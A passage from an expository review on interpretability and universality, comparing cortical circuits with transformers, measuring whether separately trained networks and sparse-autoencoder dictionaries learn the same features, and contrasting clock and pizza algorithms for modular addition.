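Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation the original experimenters also suggested, that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. If so, the auditory cortex could already do much of what vision required. They consider it an open question whether the prefrontal cortex, which differs more from the visual cortex, would have done as well.

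They doubt that any area can take on a truly new computation, even in infancy. Babies who have strokes around the time of birth often recover poorly. When language moves to the other side of the brain, it moves to the matching areas, which already help with language in healthy people. This is some evidence that cortex is not fully interchangeable, but large strokes also destroy long-distance fibres, so a healthy area may never receive the input it would need to take on a new computation.

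The ferrets are not a clean test of whether the same wiring does the same job, because their wiring changed. After injecting a tracer at one spot, Sharma and colleagues found about 12 clusters of connected cells in the rewired auditory cortex, the same as in visual cortex, but only 4 in normal auditory cortex. The input had apparently reshaped the local circuit. This is good evidence that sensory areas, at least, share a process of growth or learning, but weaker evidence for a fixed circuit with a fixed function.

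### Candidates for a canonical computation

Some neuroscientists look for a computation that recurs across the cortex, whatever wiring performs it. A leading candidate is divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the combined input to a group of neurons:

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

$D_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, and the sum covers the whole group, including neuron $i$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the maximum response, $\sigma$ keeps the result small when all the inputs are weak, and $n$ is often about 2.

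When $\gamma = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 2$, a neuron with an input of 10 and no active neighbours responds at 50. If one neighbour has an input of 20, the first neuron's response falls to 17 and the neighbour responds at 67. Doubling both inputs raises these responses only to 19 and 76. The ratio stays at 1 to 4, so the responses reflect the relative strengths of the inputs but depend little on their overall strength. A visual system can use this to recognise the same pattern in dim or bright light.

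In a 2012 review, Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued that normalization is a canonical computation. They cited evidence for it in the eye, in several visual areas of the cortex, and in the part of a fruit fly's brain that handles smell. Fruit flies have no cortex, and different mechanisms seem to carry out normalization in different places. Normalization is therefore good evidence that computations recur, but finding it in two places doesn't imply that both use the same circuit.

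Predictive coding is a more ambitious proposal, in which each area predicts the activity of the area below it and the lower area sends back only the error in that prediction. Suppose the lower area's activity is 10 and the prediction is 6, so the error is 4. If the higher area corrects half of the error at each step, its prediction rises to 8, then 9, then 9.5, and the error shrinks toward zero.

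*Canonical Microcircuits for Predictive Coding* (2012), by Andre Bastos and colleagues, matched the steps of predictive coding to the canonical microcircuit. It proposed that excitatory neurons in the upper layers send errors forward to higher areas, while those in the deep layers send predictions back. This proposal is specific enough to test by recording from each layer. However, wiring that could carry errors and predictions doesn't necessarily do so. Rodney Douglas and his colleagues had interpreted their original diagram of the microcircuit as an amplifier.

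A similar model can also learn to classify images, which brings the proposed uses of this circuit diagram to at least three. P. K. Douglas (2025), in *Computing with Canonical Microcircuits*, took standard equations for the circuit, with one inhibitory and three excitatory populations, and trained the connection strengths. A model with a single copy of the circuit recognised 97.8% of handwritten digits correctly. It isn't clear how much the circuit contributed to this accuracy, because the model also had a processing stage that imitates the retina and other trained parts before and after the circuit.

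Neuroscientists haven't agreed on a single canonical computation. Plebe traces the search back to David Marr, who tried in 1970 to derive the circuits of the cortex from general mathematical laws. Marr's theory was wrong, but he did try to explain how the circuits develop. Plebe thinks later proposals failed largely because they ignored development, and so couldn't explain how such uniform tissue comes to do such varied things. He also notes that many recent proposals describe an idealised computation without identifying the parts of the cortex that carry it out. Normalization probably has the widest support of the candidates, but it is only one step in a computation, and an area that normalizes its inputs could be doing almost anything else with them.

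### What a uniform cortex would imply about transformers

The layers of a transformer share specific operations as well as a general design. For example, each layer rescales activations according to their overall size, an operation related to divisive normalization. But knowing the formula for this operation doesn't help researchers find out which layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower.

Most of the evidence that the cortex is uniform likewise concerns its architecture and learning rule, not the algorithms its areas have learned. P. K. Douglas writes that cortical circuits start out much alike and specialise through learning, as the repeated units of a deep network do.

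Two areas developed orientation tuning in the rewired ferrets, but both were receiving visual input. The closest artificial equivalent is a pair of networks that start with different weights and train on similar pictures, so the result is an analogue of universality. Support for learned motifs would require two areas to learn the same algorithm for different problems.

### Feedforward loops in attribution graphs

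Attribution graphs let researchers count patterns in language models much as Milo and colleagues did in gene networks. In *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced these graphs, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a model they train to imitate the blocks using a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they also freeze the attention heads' choices of where to look. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes as

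$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. Researchers usually discard the weakest effects and draw the rest as arrows.

In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Michael J. Kenney counted three-node patterns in 99 attribution graphs. He compared each graph with 1,000 shuffled versions that kept every node's number of arrows and the order of the layers. Feedforward loops were more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7, more than twice the score in *E. coli*.

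The residual stream makes this much less surprising. Suppose feature X influences Y, and Y influences Z in a later layer. X's output is still in the stream when Z reads from it, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a feature's direct effect can travel through the stream alone. So X also influences Z directly, unless Z doesn't respond to the direction in which X writes. In a gene network, by contrast, X influences Z directly only if Z's DNA has a site where protein X can bind. Kenney's largest graph has 433 nodes, and his highest count of arrows is 31,265. If both figures belong to the same graph, arrows connect about a third of its pairs of nodes, compared with about 0.6% in *E. coli*.

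Kenney's shuffling should correct for this density, but it doesn't preserve each feature's position in the text. Only attention heads connect features at different positions, so arrows probably cluster by position. A graph with 10 positions of 20 features each, where half the pairs within a position are connected and no others are, would have about 1,425 feedforward loops. The same 950 arrows spread at random over all 200 features would form about 143. Position alone could produce a large excess. Biologists had a similar problem with their random networks. Ingram and colleagues mention that when researchers accounted for physical distance between nodes, the bi-fan became the most prevalent motif in both *E. coli* and yeast.

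Kenney presents the result as a check that his tool finds the expected structure. The result is evidence about how transformers pass information along, but it doesn't show that training produced a useful three-part circuit and copied it.

These loops also cannot perform the function that Alon's group found in bacteria, which depends on a protein building up over time. In a transformer, a signal passes through each layer once per token, and nothing builds up in between. An attribution graph may also fail to distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. In the two-neuron example above, when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, each input contributes exactly 1 to either neuron, so the arrows look the same. A researcher could tell the neurons apart by setting $x$ to zero, which would turn off the first and leave the second active.

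## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Neurons in separately trained networks have no common numbering. A detector for French text might be neuron 12 in one network and neuron 3,000 in another, or it might be spread over hundreds of neurons. Researchers therefore have to define a match before they can count shared features, and their results range from about 1% of neurons to most of a dictionary of learned features. Some of that range reflects real differences between networks, and the rest comes from the tools for finding features, which can give different results even on a single network.

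### Three measures and how they mislead

The most direct method is to run both networks on the same text and match each neuron in one with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate best with it. As *Zoom In* warned, two neurons can correlate strongly while detecting different things. Searching thousands of candidates also turns up some high correlations by chance.

Correlating neurons can also miss features that both networks have. For example, a second network might store the same triangle of three features in two neurons, but rotated by 45°. Feature A's direction would then be (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0). If the features appear one at a time, no neuron in one network would have a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, even though both networks represent the same three features. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a rotation can spread each neuron over thousands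 of others, which makes the best correlations far lower.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, ignores rotations. A researcher puts one network's activations in a table $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, does the same for the other network in a table $Y$, and subtracts each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

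where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This is equivalent to listing how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, and then measuring how well the two lists agree. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two triangles get a 1. But CKA gives a single number for a whole layer, so a high score doesn't reveal which features match.

CKA also gives high scores to unrelated networks if there are few inputs. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain nothing but independent random noise, with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons each. The top of the fraction averages about $nd^2$ and the bottom about $nd(n+d)$, so the score is close to

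$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The floor on the similarity score is 0.8 with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and would be 0.04 with 100,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this floor, but wide networks still tend to look more alike than narrow ones.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width. For each input $i$, a researcher finds the $k$ inputs that the network represents most similarly, and checks how many of them are the same in the other network:

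$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_X(i)$ is the set of neighbours in one network and $N_Y(i)$ is the set in the other. Unrelated networks score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 1% for $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}024$ inputs. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. The score can also be high for a shallow reason, such as both networks grouping prompts that contain the same words.

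### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. Keeping the design and the data the same gave universality its best chance. They ran every copy on 100 million tokens, found each neuron's best correlation in each of the other four copies, and subtracted a baseline:

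$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

In this formula, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the same correlation after randomly rotating the activations of each layer in copy $m$. This rotated baseline accounts for chance matches and removes any similarity that would survive a rotation, so the result reflects similarity between individual neurons rather than whole layers.

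Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, though they acknowledge there is no principled reason to choose that threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in the smallest GPT-2.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Some fire for a particular letter, others when the previous token contains a comma, and others in medical text. One suppresses years by making the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050. Most of these neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected if each represents a single feature. A neuron's best match tended to be at a similar depth in the other copy.

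*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the smallest GPT-2 through training, again with five seeds. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depended more on the threshold than on the stage of training. At three quarters, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.41% passed 0.6.

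Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the other neurons changed them very little. If so, the model could make nearly the same predictions without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Comparing the effect of ablating the universal neurons with that of ablating an equal number of ordinary neurons from the same layers would be a better test of whether universal neurons matter more.

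A catalog of neurons that recur across separately trained networks would cover very little of GPT-2. This is weak evidence that the networks have different features, because two networks in superposition can spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. Neurons seem to match more often across image models, judging by the curve and texture-boundary detectors that *Zoom In* reported in several of them. For language models, the natural next step is to undo the superposition with sparse autoencoders and compare the resulting features across networks.

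### Dictionaries that disagree about one network

Comparing dictionaries is difficult because two sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of them on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and they were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random seeds.

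An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it in the activations and one for writing it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if both of its directions gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

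Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings. One fired for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary seemed to detect fragments of words. A researcher who trained only that second dictionary might never have learned that the network could pick out those citations.

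Every comparison used the same network, so none of this disagreement is evidence against universality. But it does mean that a single dictionary isn't a complete list of what a network represents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than the one true list of features.

The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for those with more features active at once, and it increased with longer training. It was greater for older autoencoders that penalise the total strength of active features, like the one in the earlier formula, than for the newer "TopK" kind, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Earlier work on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of features were shared, but it used small dictionaries from the older kind of autoencoder.

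A missing feature may also be less missing than it looks. Suppose that one dictionary covers a three-dimensional part of the activation space with the directions

$$(1, 0, 0) \qquad (0, 1, 0) \qquad (0, 0, 1)$$

and another covers the same part with

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \qquad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

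The two sets can describe the same points, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so they share no features under the 0.7 rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines real dictionaries and reports that autoencoders can recover the same regions of the space without agreeing on the individual features. This would help researchers tell whether two networks hold the same information, but it would make explaining features one by one harder because it leaves open which set of directions to explain.

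The result can also depend on how matches are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures. The most lenient is the average similarity between each feature and its closest match, and the strictest is a one-to-one rule like Paulo and Belrose's. A dictionary could score high on the most lenient measure even if many of its features shared the same closest match, though Paulo and Belrose found that dropping the one-to-one requirement hardly changed their count.

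Better autoencoders may reduce the disagreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change in the training method makes dictionaries agree significantly more across seeds on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model stayed the same, so at least part of the original disagreement came from how the autoencoders were trained. But dictionaries can also agree because they started at the same point, which *Aligned Training* says explains another method's apparent stability. Paulo and Belrose give a similar warning about a published comparison between layers of Gemma 2, in which all the autoencoders had started from the same seed.

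### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models at once, so they did not have to match separate dictionaries afterwards. The models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, come from different organisations and split text into tokens differently. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations. Feature 8,319, for example, therefore has a different direction in each model but should have the same meaning in all of them.

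Training goes roughly as follows:

1. All four models read the same passage. A program finds places where their tokens end at the same point in the text, and records each model's residual stream there.
2. Each encoder calculates the strength of every feature.
3. Half the time, the models choose the 128 active features by adding up their strengths, after rescaling so that no model dominates. The rest of the time, one model picked at random chooses for all of them.
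4. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from those features. It also has to reconstruct them from each of the other models' feature strengths.
5. The training procedure adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce both kinds of error.

The shared dictionary was nearly as accurate as separate dictionaries, explaining an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1%. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same text, all four sets had an average of 59 features in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A typical feature's strength in one model had a correlation of 0.785 with its strength in another.

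Ognev and colleagues also measured how well separately trained dictionaries match, which makes it possible to compare disagreement between networks with disagreement between tools. These are median correlations between a feature (or a single dimension, in the last row) and its counterpart:

| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two dictionaries trained on the same model | 0.77 |
| Separate dictionaries trained on different models | 0.45 |
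| The shared dictionary in different models | 0.79 |
| Single dimensions of the residual stream in different models | 0.14 |

If autoencoders were perfectly reliable, the figure in the top row would be 1. It falls short by 0.23, all of it due to the autoencoders, because there was only one network. Comparing two models instead of one lowers the figure by a further 0.32, which presumably reflects some real difference between the networks. But the top row is based on a single pair of dictionaries for Qwen3, and the four models differ in their data, design and tokens as well as their seeds. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model from different seeds, and then several dictionaries on each copy.

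The 0.79 in the table is harder to interpret, because the training procedure rewards the agreement that this figure measures. In a smaller run, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each model's features reconstruct the other models' activations, and the typical correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698. They also compared the 50 places in the text where a feature was strongest in each model. With the requirement, 20 of these places coincided in all four models; without it, only 10 did. Much of the sharing therefore came from this requirement. Even without it, training still favored agreement, because the procedure selected which features to activate jointly across the models.

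To answer this objection, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of their four models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn. When the left-out model's own encoder selected the features, the dictionary explained about 98% as much of that model's variance as a dedicated dictionary did. The model's features also correlated with the other models' as well as if it had been included from the start. This is strong evidence that the dictionary isn't just a compromise between the models it was trained on.

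However, the new encoder learns partly from the features that the original models select. It can learn to reproduce a feature whenever the new model's activations contain the information, even if the model never uses that feature as a unit. All of these models process the same text to predict what comes next, so they are bound to hold much of the same information. The experiment shows that one list of features fits four models' activations almost as well as four separate lists do. Given how much separate dictionaries for one network differ, many other lists may fit about as well.

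Evidence for shared features is weaker when it depends less on the training. The decoder directions for the same features are more alike across models than chance would explain, but they scored only 0.34 on one measure of similarity, compared with 0.17 for randomly paired features. Ognev and colleagues also scored how well each feature tracks its model's input and how much it affects the output. These scores had correlations between models of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. A feature can therefore mean much the same thing in two models while having quite different effects on what they write. Only 24 features responded in just one model, but this is expected because the procedure favours features that every model can use. Features unique to one model could easily be in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary leaves out.

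Such a dictionary could still be very useful even if its features aren't the only possible ones, because a description of a feature in one model often carries over to the others.

### Whether better models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns whole representations rather than single features. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or whether they learned from pictures or text. Huh and colleagues compared how image models represented pictures with how language models represented the captions. The more capable the models were, the more similar these representations were.

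Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that two artefacts could make similarity scores rise with model capability. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises CKA. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every pair of layers across two models and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

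Their correction is to shuffle the captions repeatedly, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of the results exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ is the threshold from the shuffled captions. If two models score 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

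Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They describe the trend as largely gone, although 0.45 still indicates some relationship. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap barely changed, staying at about 0.85. They found the same pattern with videos. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

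*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mixes up two questions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either property could explain why their results differ. The researchers built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins the two most similar inputs with a line, then the next most similar pair that isn't already connected, and so on until all the inputs form one tree. The score is the share of lines that appear in both networks' trees. After the same correction, this score also rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs of models it tracked neighbour overlap almost perfectly.

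They then required the networks to agree on distances too, by giving each shared line or neighbour a weight:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled distances in the two networks, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. (This $\tau$ is unrelated to the threshold above.) If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$. The local and global scores kept about 85% of their value at $\tau = 1$, between 35% and 40% at 0.1, and under 6% at 0.01. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, but their rise with capability also flattened, which is more telling. So networks seem to converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on exactly how far apart they are.

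None of these measures identifies a feature. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point using an old problem from philosophy. If a brain state occurs in response to dogs, and occasionally to a horse in poor light, similarity alone can't show whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Two networks that made the same mistake would look very similar. Landau and Keren argue that researchers need to study what the rest of the system does with a state to find out what it represents.

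### Similar inputs, different decisions

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the similarity of language models at different stages of processing. They gave models from eight families 800 questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The gap was larger than 0.4 in 89 of 91 pairs of models.

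Usama and Chang conclude that models converge on how they represent a question but not on how they answer it. They expect explanations of input processing to transfer between models, but not explanations of late reasoning circuits. Small samples push CKA up, so they don't explain the low late score, but they may have inflated the early one. By the formula above, 800 inputs would give a CKA of 0.84 for pure noise in a layer with 4,096 neurons, though the floor for real activations is lower. Usama and Chang didn't apply Gröger and colleagues' correction, and they report the gap only in CKA. Their paper also gives a score of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with the late score of 0.274 unless those layers mostly come before the decision. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

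Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for the trained versions. Small samples can't easily explain this, because neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Untrained networks shared 59% of their nearest neighbours and trained ones 44%, where unrelated networks would share under 1%. One likely reason is that even an untrained transformer mixes the tokens it reads, so questions with many words in common end up with similar activations.

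A high similarity score between language models doesn't by itself show that they learned the same features. Gröger and colleagues' correction tests whether two networks are more alike than they would be if they were unrelated. Two untrained networks that read the same questions would easily pass that test without having learned any features. A better baseline for universality would be the similarity of the same networks before training. Comparisons between pictures and captions are more convincing because a picture and its caption share no pixels or words for untrained networks to preserve.

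Information that models share may also have little effect on their answers. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from the activations, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed. This is only slight evidence that shared features go unused, because the classifier is weak and may have missed most of the information in the activations about whether a model would be right.

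Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split between content and organisation in two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active whenever the construct appeared, then calculated what share of them were inactive when the same word appeared in another role, such as in a comment. A high share suggests that the model has neurons for the construct itself and not just for the word.

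The two models agreed moderately on which constructs had the highest share, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For Rust it was 0.67. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. A researcher who looked for a construct in DeepSeek at the layer where Qwen handles it might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had no neurons for it. Two models are too few to tell whether the difference comes from their data, designs or seeds.

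Usama and Chang found that models were more similar on easy grade-school maths problems, which most of them got right, than on hard ones, which most got wrong (a CKA of 0.89 compared with 0.76). They found this only in maths. On questions about science, common sense and misconceptions, models were at least as similar on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and similar activations are only indirect evidence of a similar method.

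## Whether networks trained on the same arithmetic find the same algorithm

Researchers can check Usama and Chang's guess about arithmetic by training small networks on a single task, since they can work out nearly everything such a network does. The usual task is addition modulo $p$, where numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching $p$, as the hours do on a clock. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5.

### Adding numbers by rotation

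Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorised them first, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the other sums right as well. From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores it as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
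2. It adds the two angles with the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. It scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with $k = 1$, so that each step is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. Those are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

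| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both frequencies give the right answer the highest score, but they give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding them widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. This matters more when $p$ is larger. With $p = 113$, a single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

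Nanda and colleagues gave one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. Their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with that weighted sum reduced the error on addition problems it had not seen in training. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

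### Averaging the two numbers instead

Step 2 multiplies one number's cosine by the other's, which attention can do because it scales what it copies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention fixed to draw equally on both numbers. These networks seemed to use a second algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza. They called the rotation algorithm the clock.

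The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but then averages the two points. In the example modulo 5, the average of 3 and 4 lies inside the circle at 252°. Two other pairs also add up to 2, 1 + 1 and 0 + 2, and both of their averages lie at 72°, directly opposite. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle takes both 252° and 72° to 144°, the position of 2.

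ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. At $t = 252°$ the approximation gives −0.64, while the exact value is −0.81. The circuits in trained networks are more complicated, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) interprets them as a form of numerical integration.

An average of two points on a circle is shorter when the points are further apart, so the score for a candidate picks up an extra factor:

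$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right answer now scores differently for different pairs:

| Sum modulo 5 | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, $k=1$ | Pizza, $k=2$ | Pizza, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.12 |

Two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle average to a point near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Extra frequencies help because each arranges the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

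Adjusting how much of the ordinary attention a network kept also changed which of the two algorithms it used. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. Both kinds of network were perfectly accurate, so their answers would not have revealed the difference.

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained may have used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed their test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms those networks used. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have used circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition,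 but this may partly reflect which networks people choose to analyse.

### Attempts to merge the clock and the pizza

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. If attention in the clock network had already added the angles, these inputs would trace a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as in the pizza network. The team then trained hundreds of networks and found that neurons in the two designs responded most strongly to almost the same pairs of numbers. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

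Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks kept $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ separate, forming a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. Adding the two cosines and the two sines flattens the torus into the disc. They therefore suggest that universality could mean that every network learns either one universal shape or a flattened version of it.

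The disc is less surprising than it sounds for most of these designs, because an MLP neuron's input is a weighted sum of the embeddings, and if the embeddings are circles, any such sum is a flattened torus. It is a real finding for the network with ordinary attention, whose weights change with the numbers. But it doesn't show that the clock and pizza networks are the same throughout. Zhong and colleagues had measured how the output responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The responses to the two numbers had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

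*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more abstract common algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. If the remainders are 2 and 1, for example, the number must be 11. The numbers that share a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

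A neuron with frequency 11 in a network for addition modulo 66 can do something similar, because its wave repeats every 6 numbers. When $p$ is prime, no frequency fits exactly, so a neuron is active on what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset: numbers that are neighbours once one renumbers the circle to suit that frequency. Several frequencies together single out the answer. If a network chooses $m$ frequencies at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

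$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

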